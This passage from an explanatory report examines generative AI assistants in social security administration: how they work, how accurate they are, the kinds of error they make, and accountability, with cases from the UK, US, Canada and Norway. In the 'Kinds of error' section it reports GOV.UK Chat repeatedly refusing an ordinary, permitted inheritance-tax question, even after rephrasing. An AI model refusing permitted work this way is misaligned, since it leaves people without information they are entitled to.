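# Accountability and oversight of generative AI assistants in social security administration

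## What are these assistants, and where are they in use?

Generative AI assistants in social security administration are tools that write answers or summaries, in ordinary language, about pensions, disability payments, unemployment benefit and other public support. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever text it receives. Some assistants are citizen-facing and serve the public directly, while others are staff-facing and serve officials and advisers, who then deal with the public. Governments have run simpler chatbots for years, but generative assistants reached general release only from 2025 in the United States and 2026 in Britain. Such an assistant can state a wrong rule as fluently as a right one, and a claimant (someone who receives, applies for or asks about a benefit) may lose money by believing it.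 Who should catch the mistake and who should answer for it depend on what the assistant does and whom it serves.

### Why benefit rules are hard to explain

A social security agency takes claims, checks whether each claimant meets the conditions in law, pays the money and reviews the award when circumstances change. It also has to explain the rules, which is a large job. The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays retirement and disability benefits, received about 5.1 million calls to its national number in September 2025, according to *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*, a report by AARP, the American membership organisation for older people. The ISSA, the international association of social security institutions, says governments turn to chatbots because of the volume of enquiries and the complexity of the legislation.

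Benefits are complex partly because related ones follow different rules. SSA runs both retirement benefits and Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a safety-net payment with its own conditions. The answer to a benefits question also depends on the person's circumstances. The British government's page *Benefits calculators* (2012) sends people to independent calculators, which give only an estimate that changes if the person starts work, increases their hours, has a child or moves in with a partner.

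The facts may also be held in several places. The OECD study *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes a 2015 law in Catalonia that requires energy companies to keep supplying certain households that cannot pay. Checking one household took five exchanges of data, three rounds of consent and a manual assessment. Municipalities applied the law differently because the regulation was unclear, and by one estimate more than half of the eligible households did not receive the help.

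Benefit rules also change, sometimes overnight. In spring 2020 the chatbot of NAV, Norway's labour and welfare administration, handled more than 8,000 requests a day, up from 2,000 before the pandemic. *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025) cites a review that attributed the chatbot's success to a knowledge base that staff updated daily and a permanent link to a human expert. In January 2026, MojaNorwegia reported that Norway's government had since conceded that its benefits legislation is too complex, and that a group is working to simplify the National Insurance Act.

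### How an assistant produces an answer

Older chatbots choose from a fixed list of answers. The Canada Revenue Agency had one that matched each question to a set topic and returned the stored answer. Such a chatbot can pick the wrong answer or find none, but it cannot make up a false one. A generative assistant writes each answer afresh, so it can handle unexpected wording. It can also "hallucinate", which the official user page *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains as confidently providing false information.

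The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system first finds passages in a chosen set of documents and then writes its answer from them. GOV.UK Chat, the assistant for the British government's website, works this way. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which built it, has published an unusually full account of the steps in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) and in *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record for the 2025 pilot version.

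Before anyone asks a question, GDS filters the website, which held over 700,000 pages at the time of the pilot, down to about 100,000 by removing documents that probably contain personal data or do not suit a chatbot. Software then splits each page at its headings, producing roughly 700,000 passages in total, and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Errors can enter at this stage. If the guidance is out of date or omits a point, later steps cannot correct it. Splitting can also separate a rule from its exception, which is one reason to keep the headings attached to each passage, as GDS does.

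The system first rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. A language model then sorts the remaining questions into categories such as greetings, requests for advice, and questions that government guidance can answer. At this point the system may misread what the person needs. Kowalczyk, in *'Active listening' for chat interfaces*, describes how a British government AI team analysed conversation logs from a retrieval system connected to all GOV.UK content. The team found that the system can misinterpret a user's need if it answers straight away, and that it could not handle several requests at once. Benefit claimants seem especially likely to be misunderstood, since many do not know the name of the benefit they are asking about.

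In the next step, retrieval, the system also turns the question into numbers, finds the passages closest in meaning, and re-ranks them so that current and relevant types of document come first. The passages closest in meaning may not contain the right rule. In an informal test in 2025, AARP staff called SSA's automated phone agent about 25 times, and some of its replies failed to distinguish retirement benefits from SSI. The phone agent may not use retrieval, but a search by similarity is prone to this kind of confusion because the same agency runs both benefits and they share much of their vocabulary.

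The language model then writes an answer, with an instruction to use only the retrieved passages. If the guidance covers only part of the question, GDS has the model give a partial answer. Instructions don't guarantee compliance, though, and the model can still drop a condition, merge two rules or fill a gap from its training.

A language model then checks the draft for advice, tone and quality before the user sees it. This filter can let a wrong answer through, or it can block a right one and so lower the answer rate, which is the share of questions within the assistant's scope that it answers. GDS accepts that no such application is "completely foolproof". Finally, the system attaches links to the pages it used. An answer can still be wrong when its links are correct, and only a reader who opens the page and knows what to look for will notice the error.

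GDS scores "groundedness" (whether an answer sticks to the retrieved text) separately from factual accuracy and completeness. It is right to do so, because an answer can follow its source and still be wrong for the person who asked if the source is about another benefit.

### Three uses

Answering the public is the most visible use, and the one with the least protection, since nobody stands between the assistant and the claimant.

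Some assistants look up rules for caseworkers, the officials or advisers who help claimants or handle their claims. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the chief AI officer of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), Brian Peltier, said at a conference in June 2026 that the agency has a retrieval tool of this kind, built on its own policy documents, and that frontline employees use it daily. A caseworker may know enough to reject a bad answer, but whether caseworkers do so in practice is an empirical question.

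Summarising case material differs from both because the text concerns one person. Jack Smalligan of the Urban Institute, a research organisation, told AARP that a disability claimant can arrive with 1,000 pages or more of medical evidence. SSA already uses an AI tool to analyse such records, and the Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes federal funding to improve it. In Norway, Andresen and Nygaard (2026), in *Menneske og maskin* ("Human and machine"), had NAV counsellors try a research prototype that helps assess what a jobseeker or claimant needs. In focus groups, the counsellors thought it could save time and reduce the risk of overlooking something important, but they would trust it only if they could see how it worked. These are opinions about a prototype, not measurements of error. Claimants also cannot correct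 a summary that stays inside the agency, whereas they can check an answer about the rules against the published rules.

### Information, advice and decision

An assistant's output can be general information (what the rules say for everyone), individual advice (what they mean for one person's facts) or a decision (a binding ruling on that person's claim, which the person can normally challenge). Agencies present their assistants as giving general information only, but an answer can easily go beyond that in a single sentence.

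HMRC, the British tax authority, runs Tax-Free Childcare, a subsidy for working parents. The question "Is there an income limit?" calls for general information, which is that a parent loses eligibility above £100,000. In May 2026 Dan Neidle, founder of the think tank Tax Policy Associates, asked GOV.UK Chat a slightly different question, whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his eligibility. According to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*, the assistant replied that he would still be eligible because the scheme "does not have an upper income limit".

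The stated reason is false general information. "You would still be eligible" is individual advice, however the tool is labelled, because it applies a rule to one person's salary. Even a correct statement of the limit would not have settled whether the parent is eligible, because the rise puts the parent exactly on the threshold, where a bonus, some interest on savings or a pension contribution decides the outcome. Only HMRC can make the decision. The answer also does not show which step failed. The search may have found a page about another childcare scheme, or the model may have made the sentence up.

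GDS tried to prevent this. *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, the launch announcement (Hargrove, 2026), says GOV.UK Chat "does not attempt to provide advice", and the consumer organisation Which? reports that it is designed to avoid direct financial or legal advice where the answer depends on personal circumstances. Yet in its transparency record, GDS also promises users "personalised answers" and guidance "tailored to their specific circumstances". These aims conflict. People mostly ask about benefits because of their own situation, and the more closely an answer fits that situation, the more it works as advice.

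America.gov, the US government's new general portal, also lets users upload a PDF letter from an agency and ask questions about it (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*). Answers about a claimant's own letter are unlikely to stay general.

Protections depend on the category. In the appeals and review field of its record, the Government Digital Service states that the tool neither makes nor assists decisions, so there is nothing to appeal, but the parent in Neidle's hypothetical could still lose the subsidy.

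### What accountability means

Accountability is a relation between two parties. One has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, and the other, such as a parliament, auditor, ombudsman or court, can question that conduct, judge it and impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens set out this definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) and calls the second party a "forum". Madalina Busuioc applied the definition to AI in government in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). She argues that opaque systems weaken the relation at every stage: the forum gets poorer information, officials struggle to explain an output, and failures become harder to diagnose and correct.

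Legal liability is narrower than accountability. It is a court-enforceable duty to compensate for or otherwise remedy a wrong. Blame is looser, since anyone can blame anyone and the target need not reply. Each can exist without the others. After a wrong answer about childcare, a newspaper might blame the company that supplied the language model, though the company owes the paper's readers no explanation. A court might find that nobody has to pay, and a parliamentary committee could still summon the minister to account for how officials tested the tool.

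In a 2025 letter to SSA, posted on the Senate Finance Committee's website, US senators criticised the agency's "hasty AI rollouts" on its national phone number and on the phones of its 1,200 field offices. They wrote that these rollouts had made it harder for people to get benefits they had earned. This is a limited example of accountability, since the senators questioned and judged the agency's conduct but a letter alone imposes no consequence.

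### Where the assistants are in use

In two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service [GDS], 2026). GDS released it in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without announcing it until 14 May, by which time 7,800 people had used it. The three most popular subjects were benefits, tax, and driving and transport. In August, *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (GDS, 2026) still described it as "an experimental AI tool".

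SSA operates on a far larger scale. Its phone agent started in April 2025, and that September automated self-service handled 1.6 million calls. The agency put the share of calls handled this way at 40% for fiscal year 2026 (*Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026*, 2026). That figure combines call routing and voice recognition, so it does not show how many callers got a generated answer or how many of those answers were correct. SSA also introduced a general chatbot for its staff to use in drafting, summarising and research. Government Executive's *SSA is rolling out a new chatbot for employees* (2025) links it to the agency's plan to make up for job cuts with technology. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence" and lists these tools on its website under *Super intelligence at Social Security*.

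America.gov opened on 29 September 2026. It draws on roughly 29,000 government websites and runs on Gemini, from Google, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026) confirms Google's involvement. An executive order makes the site the "single point of entry" to the federal services it covers. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has a more limited tool on its "Contact Us" page. It points veterans to information about benefits and services but cannot connect them to a person, according to FedScoop's *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year*.

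Norway is the clearest case of generative AI work outside English-speaking countries. *AI-powered seamless service*, a page from Sweden's digital government agency, Digg, describes an assistant for funeral benefit applications that a team is developing with NAV and the Norwegian tax administration.

| Country | Body | User | Task | Date | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | GDS | Public, in the GOV.UK app | Answers from government guidance | March 2026 (quiet release), May 2026 (launch) | Live, labelled experimental | Hargrove |
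| US | SSA | Callers to the national number | Spoken answers, self-service | April 2025 | Live | AARP |
| US | SSA | Frontline staff | Policy lookup with links | In use by June 2026 | Live, used daily | MeriTalk |
| US | SSA | Employees generally | Drafting, summarising, research | April 2025 | Rollout announced | Government Executive |
| US | Federal government (America.gov) | Public | Answers about federal services | September 2026 | Live, information only | FedScoop |
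| US | VA | Veterans | Directions to benefit information | By August 2026 | Beta test | FedScoop |
| Norway | NAV and tax administration | Public | Help with funeral benefit applications | Launch goal 2025 | In development | Digg |
| Norway | Researchers, with NAV counsellors | Counsellors | Support for needs assessments | Report 2026 | Research prototype | Andresen and Nygaard |

Chatbots in the broad sense are much more widespread than the table suggests. The OECD paper of June 2025 lists Austria, Australia, Belgium, Finland, France, Germany, Korea, Norway, Spain and the United States as using them in social services. Kela, Finland's social insurance institution, has two, which help people find information and fill in applications in Finnish and Swedish. In a 2021 ISSA survey of 166 government agencies, 26% already had a chatbot and another 59% planned one within three years. But that survey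 predates the spread of generative tools, and a count of chatbots does little to show how many of them write their own answers. When the OECD looked for mature, well-documented uses of AI in social security, it found few, and the Catalan system it chose applies fixed rules and always gives the same output for the same input.

Several of the tools in the table will soon do more than provide information. America.gov's operators plan to let people complete forms, applications and renewals on the site from 2027. GDS intends to experiment with agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions. SSA asked the public and industry for ideas about agentic AI, with replies due in September 2026. But FedScoop's *SSA seeks direction for new enterprise AI strategy* found only one agentic project in the agency's inventory, a tool for software developers that SSA had not yet deployed.

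## How often are chatbot answers about benefits wrong, and in what ways?

GOV.UK Chat has the best-documented record of any government assistant. In its latest published tests, about 90% of its answers met the graders' standard, and it answered 88% of the questions within its scope. Both figures cover every subject on the government website, and there seems to be no public figure of the same quality for benefits alone. The other evidence comes from general tests, a few experiments by journalists and, for comparison, an audit of telephone staff in Canada. Because these tests define a right answer differently, the definitions matter about as much as the percentages.

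### What the GOV.UK Chat pilots measured

In 2023 the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first version of its GOV.UK chatbot on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. GDS tried it on colleagues and a dozen users, then invited 1,000 people to use it. Experts checked a sample of the answers. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (GDS, 2024) reports that the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. In a few cases the chatbot made up information, mostly when a question was ambiguous or inappropriate.

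In the first of two later public pilots, 10,136 people asked a web version 23,838 questions, and Government Digital Service (GDS) staff scored 1,084 of the question-and-answer pairs by hand. In the second, 641 people used the assistant inside the GOV.UK app for four weeks and asked 2,670 questions, and the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. GDS attributes the improvement to its data scientists' work and to better underlying models.

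Subject experts and automated tools mark an answer as "accurate" only if it meets all the standards of content published on GOV.UK. An answer that gets three points right and omits a fourth should therefore fail. The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that failures are often of this kind, with the assistant answering some parts of a question and leaving out others. For the automated marking, the team pairs test questions with an "ideal answer", and a language model does the scoring. The GDS transparency record lists measures including factual precision (how much of what the assistant wrote is right) and factual recall (how much of what it should have written is there).

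The 10% failure rate counts incomplete answers as well as false ones, so the share of answers containing a falsehood could be far lower. The published figure does not show how many were false, or give a separate rate for benefits. Answers about benefits might fail more often than average because the rules have so many conditions, or less often because the guidance on the main benefits is some of the most heavily used on the site.

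The accuracy rate also needs to be read alongside the answer rate, because a tool that answered only the easiest questions could score close to 100% and still be of little use. In the web pilot, GOV.UK Chat could not confidently answer some questions because of how people phrased them, and some of those people got no answer. The Government Digital Service (GDS) then let the assistant ask a clarifying question when the original was ambiguous, and the answer rate for in-scope questions is now 88%. Some of the remaining questions go unanswered deliberately, because GDS prefers no answer to a misleading one where published guidance is limited.

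Suppose people ask the assistant 1,000 questions that it should be able to handle. At an 88% answer rate, it answers 880 of them and leaves 120 unanswered. If the 90% accuracy rate applies to those 880 answers, 792 meet the standard and 88 fall short, so about 79% of the 1,000 questions get a fully satisfactory answer.

That calculation assumes that both rates describe the same kind of questions and that the 90% covers only answered questions. GDS does not state this explicitly. If the 90% came from the same set and counted unanswered questions as failures, there would have to be 900 accurate answers, but only 880 people get an answer. If it counted every non-answer as acceptable, there would be 780 good answers and 100 bad ones, which is nearly the same result. The larger uncertainty is whether pilot users asked the same sort of questions as the public does.

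The Government Digital Service's launch announcement provides some evidence from live use. It reports that people asked more than 15,000 questions in the seven weeks after the quiet release in March 2026, and that performance matched the recent pilot, but it gives no sample or score. If every question had been in scope, the pilot's rates would mean that about 1,300 answers fell short and 1,800 questions went unanswered. The true numbers are probably lower because some questions will have been out of scope.

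Canada has been testing a comparable tool, AI Answers, on its federal website. It draws on dozens of institutions and has tailored instructions for some, including Employment and Social Development Canada, which is responsible for public pensions and employment insurance. In a blog post it has since updated, the Government of Canada (2025) reports accuracy of 94%, 95% and 96.7% in three successive trials, as the tool expanded from 2 web pages to 112. Experts evaluated 30% of the 7,851 questions. The results table does not define accuracy, so AI Answers may have scored higher than GOV.UK Chat because its answers were marked more leniently.

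### General chatbots

Many people will ask ChatGPT or Gemini about benefits instead of using the government's own tool. The largest test of how well such chatbots answer is CitizenQuery-UK, a set of 22,066 questions and answers about British public services. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues built it from 2,781 GOV.UK pages (*The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, 2026). For each page, the language model Qwen 2.5 generated synthetic questions that people of different ages, incomes and levels of education might ask, in a style modelled on posts from Reddit and other forums. It also generated the answers that the page supports.

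The researchers then tested 11 general models on 7,355 of the questions, except for the ChatGPT models, which were given a sample of 500. None of the models had web search, so they had to rely on their training. Another model split every reply into single claims and checked each one against the expected answer.

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low. Precision is the share of the chatbot's claims that the expected answer supports. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1. If the expected answer holds six facts and the chatbot makes ten claims, five of them supported, then precision is 0.5, recall is 0.83 and the score is about 0.63.

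This recall formula counts supported claims without checking that they cover different facts. A chatbot could state five of the six facts in an expected answer, repeat one in other words, and still get a perfect score of 1. This is a real risk because the models made, on average, between 5 and 17 more claims per answer than the expected answers contained.

Average scores ran from 0.75 for Kimi-K2-Instruct to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These averages obscure what Majithia and colleagues call a "long tail" of bad answers. Half of the answers from OpenAI's o3 scored 0.96 or higher, but its mean was only 0.81. If five answers in six scored 0.96 and the sixth scored zero, the mean would be 0.80 and the spread would be close to the reported one. The real distribution is surely messier, and a low score can mean that an answer was true but off the point. Still, for someone asking a single question,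 a tool that is usually excellent and sometimes useless is harder to deal with than a uniformly mediocre one, because the user can't tell from the reply which kind of answer it is.

The models also rarely declined to answer, doing so in at most 1.4% of cases. The detector wrongly flags about 0.7% of ordinary answers as refusals, so most of the measured rates are hard to tell from zero. GOV.UK Chat, the official tool, leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered, so claimants who use it sometimes get no answer where a general chatbot would guess.

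The Open Data Institute, the British non-profit behind the benchmark, says that accuracy dropped when researchers experimented with "forcing models to be more concise". In the experiment, the researchers showed the models three sample questions and answers. Six models then wrote less, and five of those six scored lower. The drops were small, between about 0.01 and 0.05, and the scoring formula may account for some of them, since a longer answer has more chances to include supported claims. This is weak evidence that brevity harms accuracy, but it is reason enough to retest an assistant after changing the length of its answers.

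These models are no longer the newest, and better ones may give fewer very poor answers. In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that answers to many of the questions were reliable, but some chatbots gave old figures as current or presented the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

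Repeating the questions daily is the most useful part of the design, because a single round cannot show whether answers change. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an account of the findings by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Several of them gave the right year for England's last major football trophy on some days and the wrong year on others. Answers to benefits questions could vary in the same way, so that two claimants with identical circumstances would get different answers depending on when they asked. However, only a few of the 22 questions concern payments of any kind, so the benchmark cannot provide an error rate for benefits.

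For *Can AI answer your money questions?*, the consumer organisation Which? asked five free chatbots 15 common questions about personal finance and had its experts mark the answers. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. These scores are average marks out of 20 converted to percentages, not the share of answers that were correct. The question about how much the state pension is worth was among the three answered best, which makes sense because it asks for a published figure. Whether a particular person will receive the full amount is a harder question, and more typical of those a benefits office handles.

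America.gov opened only in September 2026, and no public test of its answers about benefits seems to have appeared yet. Results for Gemini and Grok, the models it runs on, are not enough to judge its accuracy, which also depends on which government websites it searches for each question and whether it finds the right page.

### The human comparison

Whether an error rate of 10% is high depends on the alternative. When GOV.UK Chat launched, Ian Murray, the British minister for digital government, told The Times that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context", according to LBC. The best public evidence on human accuracy comes from a Canadian tax agency, though it also pays benefits.

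Between February and May 2025, staff of Canada's Auditor General made 167 calls to the Canada Revenue Agency with questions that did not concern any particular account. They waited an average of 39 minutes to reach someone on the benefits line. The Auditor General's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* reports that agents gave accurate answers to 17% of questions on individual tax, 54% on business tax and 56% on benefits, but only 33% of the benefits answers were complete. The auditors also found that accuracy made up less than 9% of an agent's performance score, which may help to explain the results.

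The audit also covered Charlie, the agency's older chatbot, which Escoto (2025) describes as rule-based. *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), a National Post article reposted by Unpublished, reports that Charlie answered two of the auditors' six questions accurately, while other publicly available AI tools answered five. It also reports that Charlie's generative successor was about 90% accurate before release. The agency could not confirm the new chatbot's accuracy in real use, according to iPhone in Canada's *Auditor General Slams Ottawa’s $18 Million CRA Chatbot ‘Charlie’* (2025). The new chatbot now answers general tax questions around the clock, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *CRA's online chat services*.

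Ranking the scores of 17% for staff, 33% for the old chatbot, Charlie, and 90% for the new one would be misleading. The staff figure comes from calls by outside auditors, while the 90% comes from the agency's own testing of its own product, and the questions were different. Charlie was asked only six questions, so one more correct answer would have raised its score by 17 percentage points. The 17% is also the worst of the three staff results, and the staff result for benefits is more than three times as high.

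The British and Canadian figures are also hard to compare because the answers were marked by different rules, though here applying the GDS rule to both would favour the chatbot. GDS fails an answer that leaves something out. Under that rule, at most 33% of the Canadian benefits calls would have passed, because only 33% of the answers were complete. However, the auditors chose their own questions, which may have been harder than those people typed into the GOV.UK app.

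The audit shows that a claimant's realistic alternative to a chatbot can be poor. Someone who telephones instead may wait more than half an hour for an answer that is about as likely to be wrong as right. But the audit does not support Murray's claim about Britain. Testing that claim would mean putting the same questions to GOV.UK Chat and to British call-centre staff, and having the same people mark both sets of answers without knowing their source. The staff would also need to be free to ask questions back, since that is one of the main advantages of talking to a person.

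AI experts Escoto interviewed thought it was risky for the agency to turn to AI while its staff struggled to give correct answers. The concern has some merit, because if staff get a rule wrong due to unclear written guidance, a chatbot that uses the same guidance may get it wrong too, and nobody at the agency will be well placed to notice.

| Source | Who or what answered | Answers graded | Standard | Result |
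|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | GOV.UK Chat | 1,084 (web pilot) and 1,338 (app pilot) | Meets all standards of published content | 90% in the latest figure |
| Government of Canada | AI Answers | Experts evaluated 30% of 7,851 | Not defined in the results table | 94% to 96.7% |
| Majithia and colleagues | 11 general models | 7,355 per model, or 500 for ChatGPT models | Claims match a model-written expected answer | Mean score 0.75 to 0.87 |
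| Which? | 5 free general chatbots | 15 per chatbot | Expert's mark for accuracy, out of 20 | 58% to 67% |
| Auditor General of Canada | Tax agency staff, benefits line | Part of 167 calls | Accuracy and completeness, scored separately | 56% accurate, 33% complete |
| Unpublished | Charlie (rule-based) | 6 | Accurate answer | 2 of 6 |
| Unpublished | Other public AI tools | 6 | Accurate answer | 5 of 6 |

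### Kinds of error

Sorting chatbots' mistakes by type shows claimants what to watch for, which an error rate alone cannot do. The public tests contain enough real cases to do this, although some of the clearest are about tax rather than benefits.

**Wrong rule.** Guardian's Allowance is a British payment for people who bring up a child whose parents have died. The Open Data Institute found that GPT-OSS-20B, a model in the CitizenQuery test, restricted it to the guardian of a child who has died. Most readers would notice that this makes no sense. The answer also wrongly excluded anyone who receives other benefits for the child. That mistake is more dangerous because it sounds like an ordinary benefit rule, so a guardian who already gets Child Benefit might well decide not to claim.

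A wrong rule can also lead people to do things they don't need to do. Another model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrongly said that a parent needs a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate. Getting one would cause the parent needless expense and worry. GOV.UK Chat made a milder mistake of this kind at its launch. Dan Neidle, a tax expert who tested it, asked about tax on two MacBooks sold on eBay for £1,300. According to LBC, the assistant replied that this depended on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called the answer "stupid", because that tax does not apply to a MacBook.

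The best-known case of a missing exception is the answer Neidle got about Tax-Free Childcare, which falsely said there was no £100,000 income limit. Gaps in the retrieved passages may often lead to false statements like this one, because a language model can easily conclude that no limit exists when the passages don't mention one.

Which? found a clearer case of omission when it asked GOV.UK Chat about tax on rental income. The assistant correctly gave the £1,000 tax-free allowance, the reporting thresholds and the registration deadline. It left out that a landlord must choose between the allowance and deducting actual expenses, that mortgage interest is not a simple deduction, and that new digital reporting rules had applied since April 2026 to landlords earning over £50,000. When Which? then asked directly about the digital rules, the assistant gave their thresholds and dates. The information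 was therefore in its documents, but a person who had never heard of the rules would not have known to ask for it.

Chatbots sometimes apply benefit rules to the wrong UK nation or give out-of-date rates. Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that the Sure Start Maternity Grant was available in Scotland, but Scotland has its own payment instead. According to the TRT Haber account, several chatbots cited a weekly asylum support rate of £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. In some answers, Gemini and Claude presented the old figure as current a year after the change.

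Retrieval should help chatbots avoid giving out-of-date benefit rates. According to a transparency record from the Government Digital Service (GDS), GOV.UK Chat's search index receives each page as GDS publishes or updates it, so a new rate can reach the assistant without anyone retraining a model. Retrieval helps less with differences between UK countries, because GOV.UK Chat draws only on GOV.UK and the Scottish Government publishes guidance on its own benefits elsewhere. Even when it works perfectly, the assistant can probably do little more for a claimant asking about those benefits than point to another website.

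**Chatbots can fail to ask for a decisive fact.** In the Open Data Institute's example, a small charity asked when its tax return was due. Qwen3-32B gave the standard Self Assessment deadline without asking what legal form the charity took, which determines both the type of return and the date. For benefits, the decisive fact is more likely to be the person's savings, age or immigration status, or whether they live with a partner.

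Chatbots can ask such questions. When Which? asked the five general chatbots in its test how much it could borrow for a mortgage, three requested both the salary and the deposit, and the other two at first requested only the salary. GOV.UK Chat can now ask for clarification too, but GDS designed this for ambiguous questions, and many benefits questions are clear but impossible to answer without more information. For example, the answer to "Can I get Universal Credit if I work 20 hours a week?" depends on the person's earnings, savings and household, and the assistant has to identify from the rules that those facts are missing.

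Chatbots can also refuse questions needlessly. A writer for Which? asked GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and got replies such as "I cannot give advice". On the third attempt, the assistant said its answer did not meet its content guidelines because it might be unclear or misleading, or amount to professional advice, and suggested rephrasing the question. The writer rephrased it, but the assistant still would not answer. It could have set out the general rules on gifts and exemptions that GOV.UK publishes, without recommending anything.

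GDS could loosen the filter, but more answers like the one on childcare would then get through. Refusal is the least deceptive of the five errors, because the person knows that the question is still unanswered. It does the most harm when the alternative is a telephone line that nobody answers.

### Why an omission can cost as much as a false statement

If GOV.UK Chat had answered Neidle's question by explaining how Tax-Free Childcare works and how to apply, but had left out the income limit, every sentence would have been true. A parent could still have accepted the rise to £100,000, gone over the limit because of some interest on savings, and lost a subsidy worth up to £2,000 a year for each child. The loss would be the same as with the false answer, because both answers lead the parent to the same decision.

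Leaving out a deadline can also cost a claimant money. In England and Wales, a parent normally has to claim the Sure Start Maternity Grant, a single payment of £500, within six months of the birth. If an assistant correctly describes who qualifies but omits the time limit, a mother who then claims in the seventh month gets nothing, just as if it had wrongly told her that she did not qualify.

Omissions are also harder to catch than false statements. A false statement contradicts the page the assistant links to, so a careful reader may notice it. When a condition is missing, everything in the answer agrees with the page. To notice the omission, the reader would have to read the whole page and recognise which of its conditions applies to them, and people use an assistant largely to avoid that work.

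Graders face the same difficulty, so they need a list of what a complete answer contains before they start marking. The list should also show which points are decisive. An answer about childcare that covers nine points out of ten is much worse if it omits the income limit than if it omits a helpline's opening hours, but a simple count scores both the same. GDS's all-or-nothing standard is crude, but it at least fails an answer that omits the limit.

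Complaints will not reveal many of these cases either, because people rarely complain about a benefit or a deadline they have never heard of. Majithia and colleagues describe the harm from wrong answers to such questions as "likely invisible". An agency that relied on complaints to measure accuracy would probably miss omissions more often than any other kind of error.

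## What goes wrong in AI-written summaries of claims and rules?

An omission is even harder to catch when an assistant summarises a claim for a caseworker, because the claimant usually doesn't see the summary. The summary may also stay on file for years. A later caseworker with a thick file and little time may read it instead of the medical letters, and later summaries may draw on it.

If an assistant summarises a chapter of guidance for a team and leaves out an exception, the team may get the rule wrong for every claimant the exception covers. But anyone who doubts the summary can check it against the guidance. A summary of one person's file is harder to check, because often only the agency holds all the original documents.

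There is almost no public research on AI summaries of benefit claims. The nearest evidence comes from social care, the support that British councils arrange for children at risk and for adults who need help with daily life.

### How a missing sentence can change an award

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) is a British benefit for people whose illness or disability makes daily tasks or getting around difficult. Part of it depends on a points score for walking. Someone who can walk more than 50 metres but no more than 200 scores 4 points, and someone who can walk no more than 20 metres scores 12. The standard rate for mobility requires 8 points and the enhanced rate requires 12. If a person's condition varies, the score normally depends on what they can do on more than half of days.

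In an invented example, a physiotherapist writes that a claimant "can walk about 100 metres before resting. On four or five days a week, pain stops her after 15 metres." An assistant shortens this to "can walk about 100 metres before resting". A decision-maker who reads only the summary gives her 4 points for walking, and unless she scores elsewhere she gets nothing for mobility. The full letter supports 12 points and the enhanced rate, which is worth more than £75 a week.

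As with a chatbot's omissions, only someone who read the full letter first would catch the error, because the summary repeats the physiotherapist's words exactly.

A summary can also present a guess as a fact. Suppose a claimant tells an official that her partner moved out "around March, I think", and the summary gives the date as March. If his new tenancy began in April, her honest guess looks like a false statement. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens in benefit files.

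### Errors that social workers have found

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 39 people about AI transcription tools. Most were social workers in England and Scotland who used them. The tools record a conversation and write an official document from it, so they can mishear as well as summarise badly. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described the findings at a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, which published the transcript as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

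In the most serious example, the tool wrote that a person had shown signs of suicidal thinking, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker removed the passage before the document reached the council's system. Other documents contained the wrong people's names. In some, remarks about the weather or a pet obscured the fact that parents' arguments were distressing a child. One social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

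These interviews cannot show how common such errors are. According to CELCIS's transcript, councils have mostly evaluated the tools by how much time they save, and few have had the resources to study the quality of the records. The interviewees were confident that they caught the errors in their own documents, but some had seen likely errors in their colleagues' work. Some read every line, while others spent two minutes looking for obvious errors.

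Imogen Parker, also of the institute, adds that the study covered 17 councils and that one transcription tool was used by 85 councils in 2025. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026) writes that councils have no detailed comparison of the tools' accuracy or bias to consult when they buy one. She also allows that the tools, used responsibly, may produce notes as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's. Her point is fair because the interviews had no human error rate for comparison.

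### Different wording for men and women

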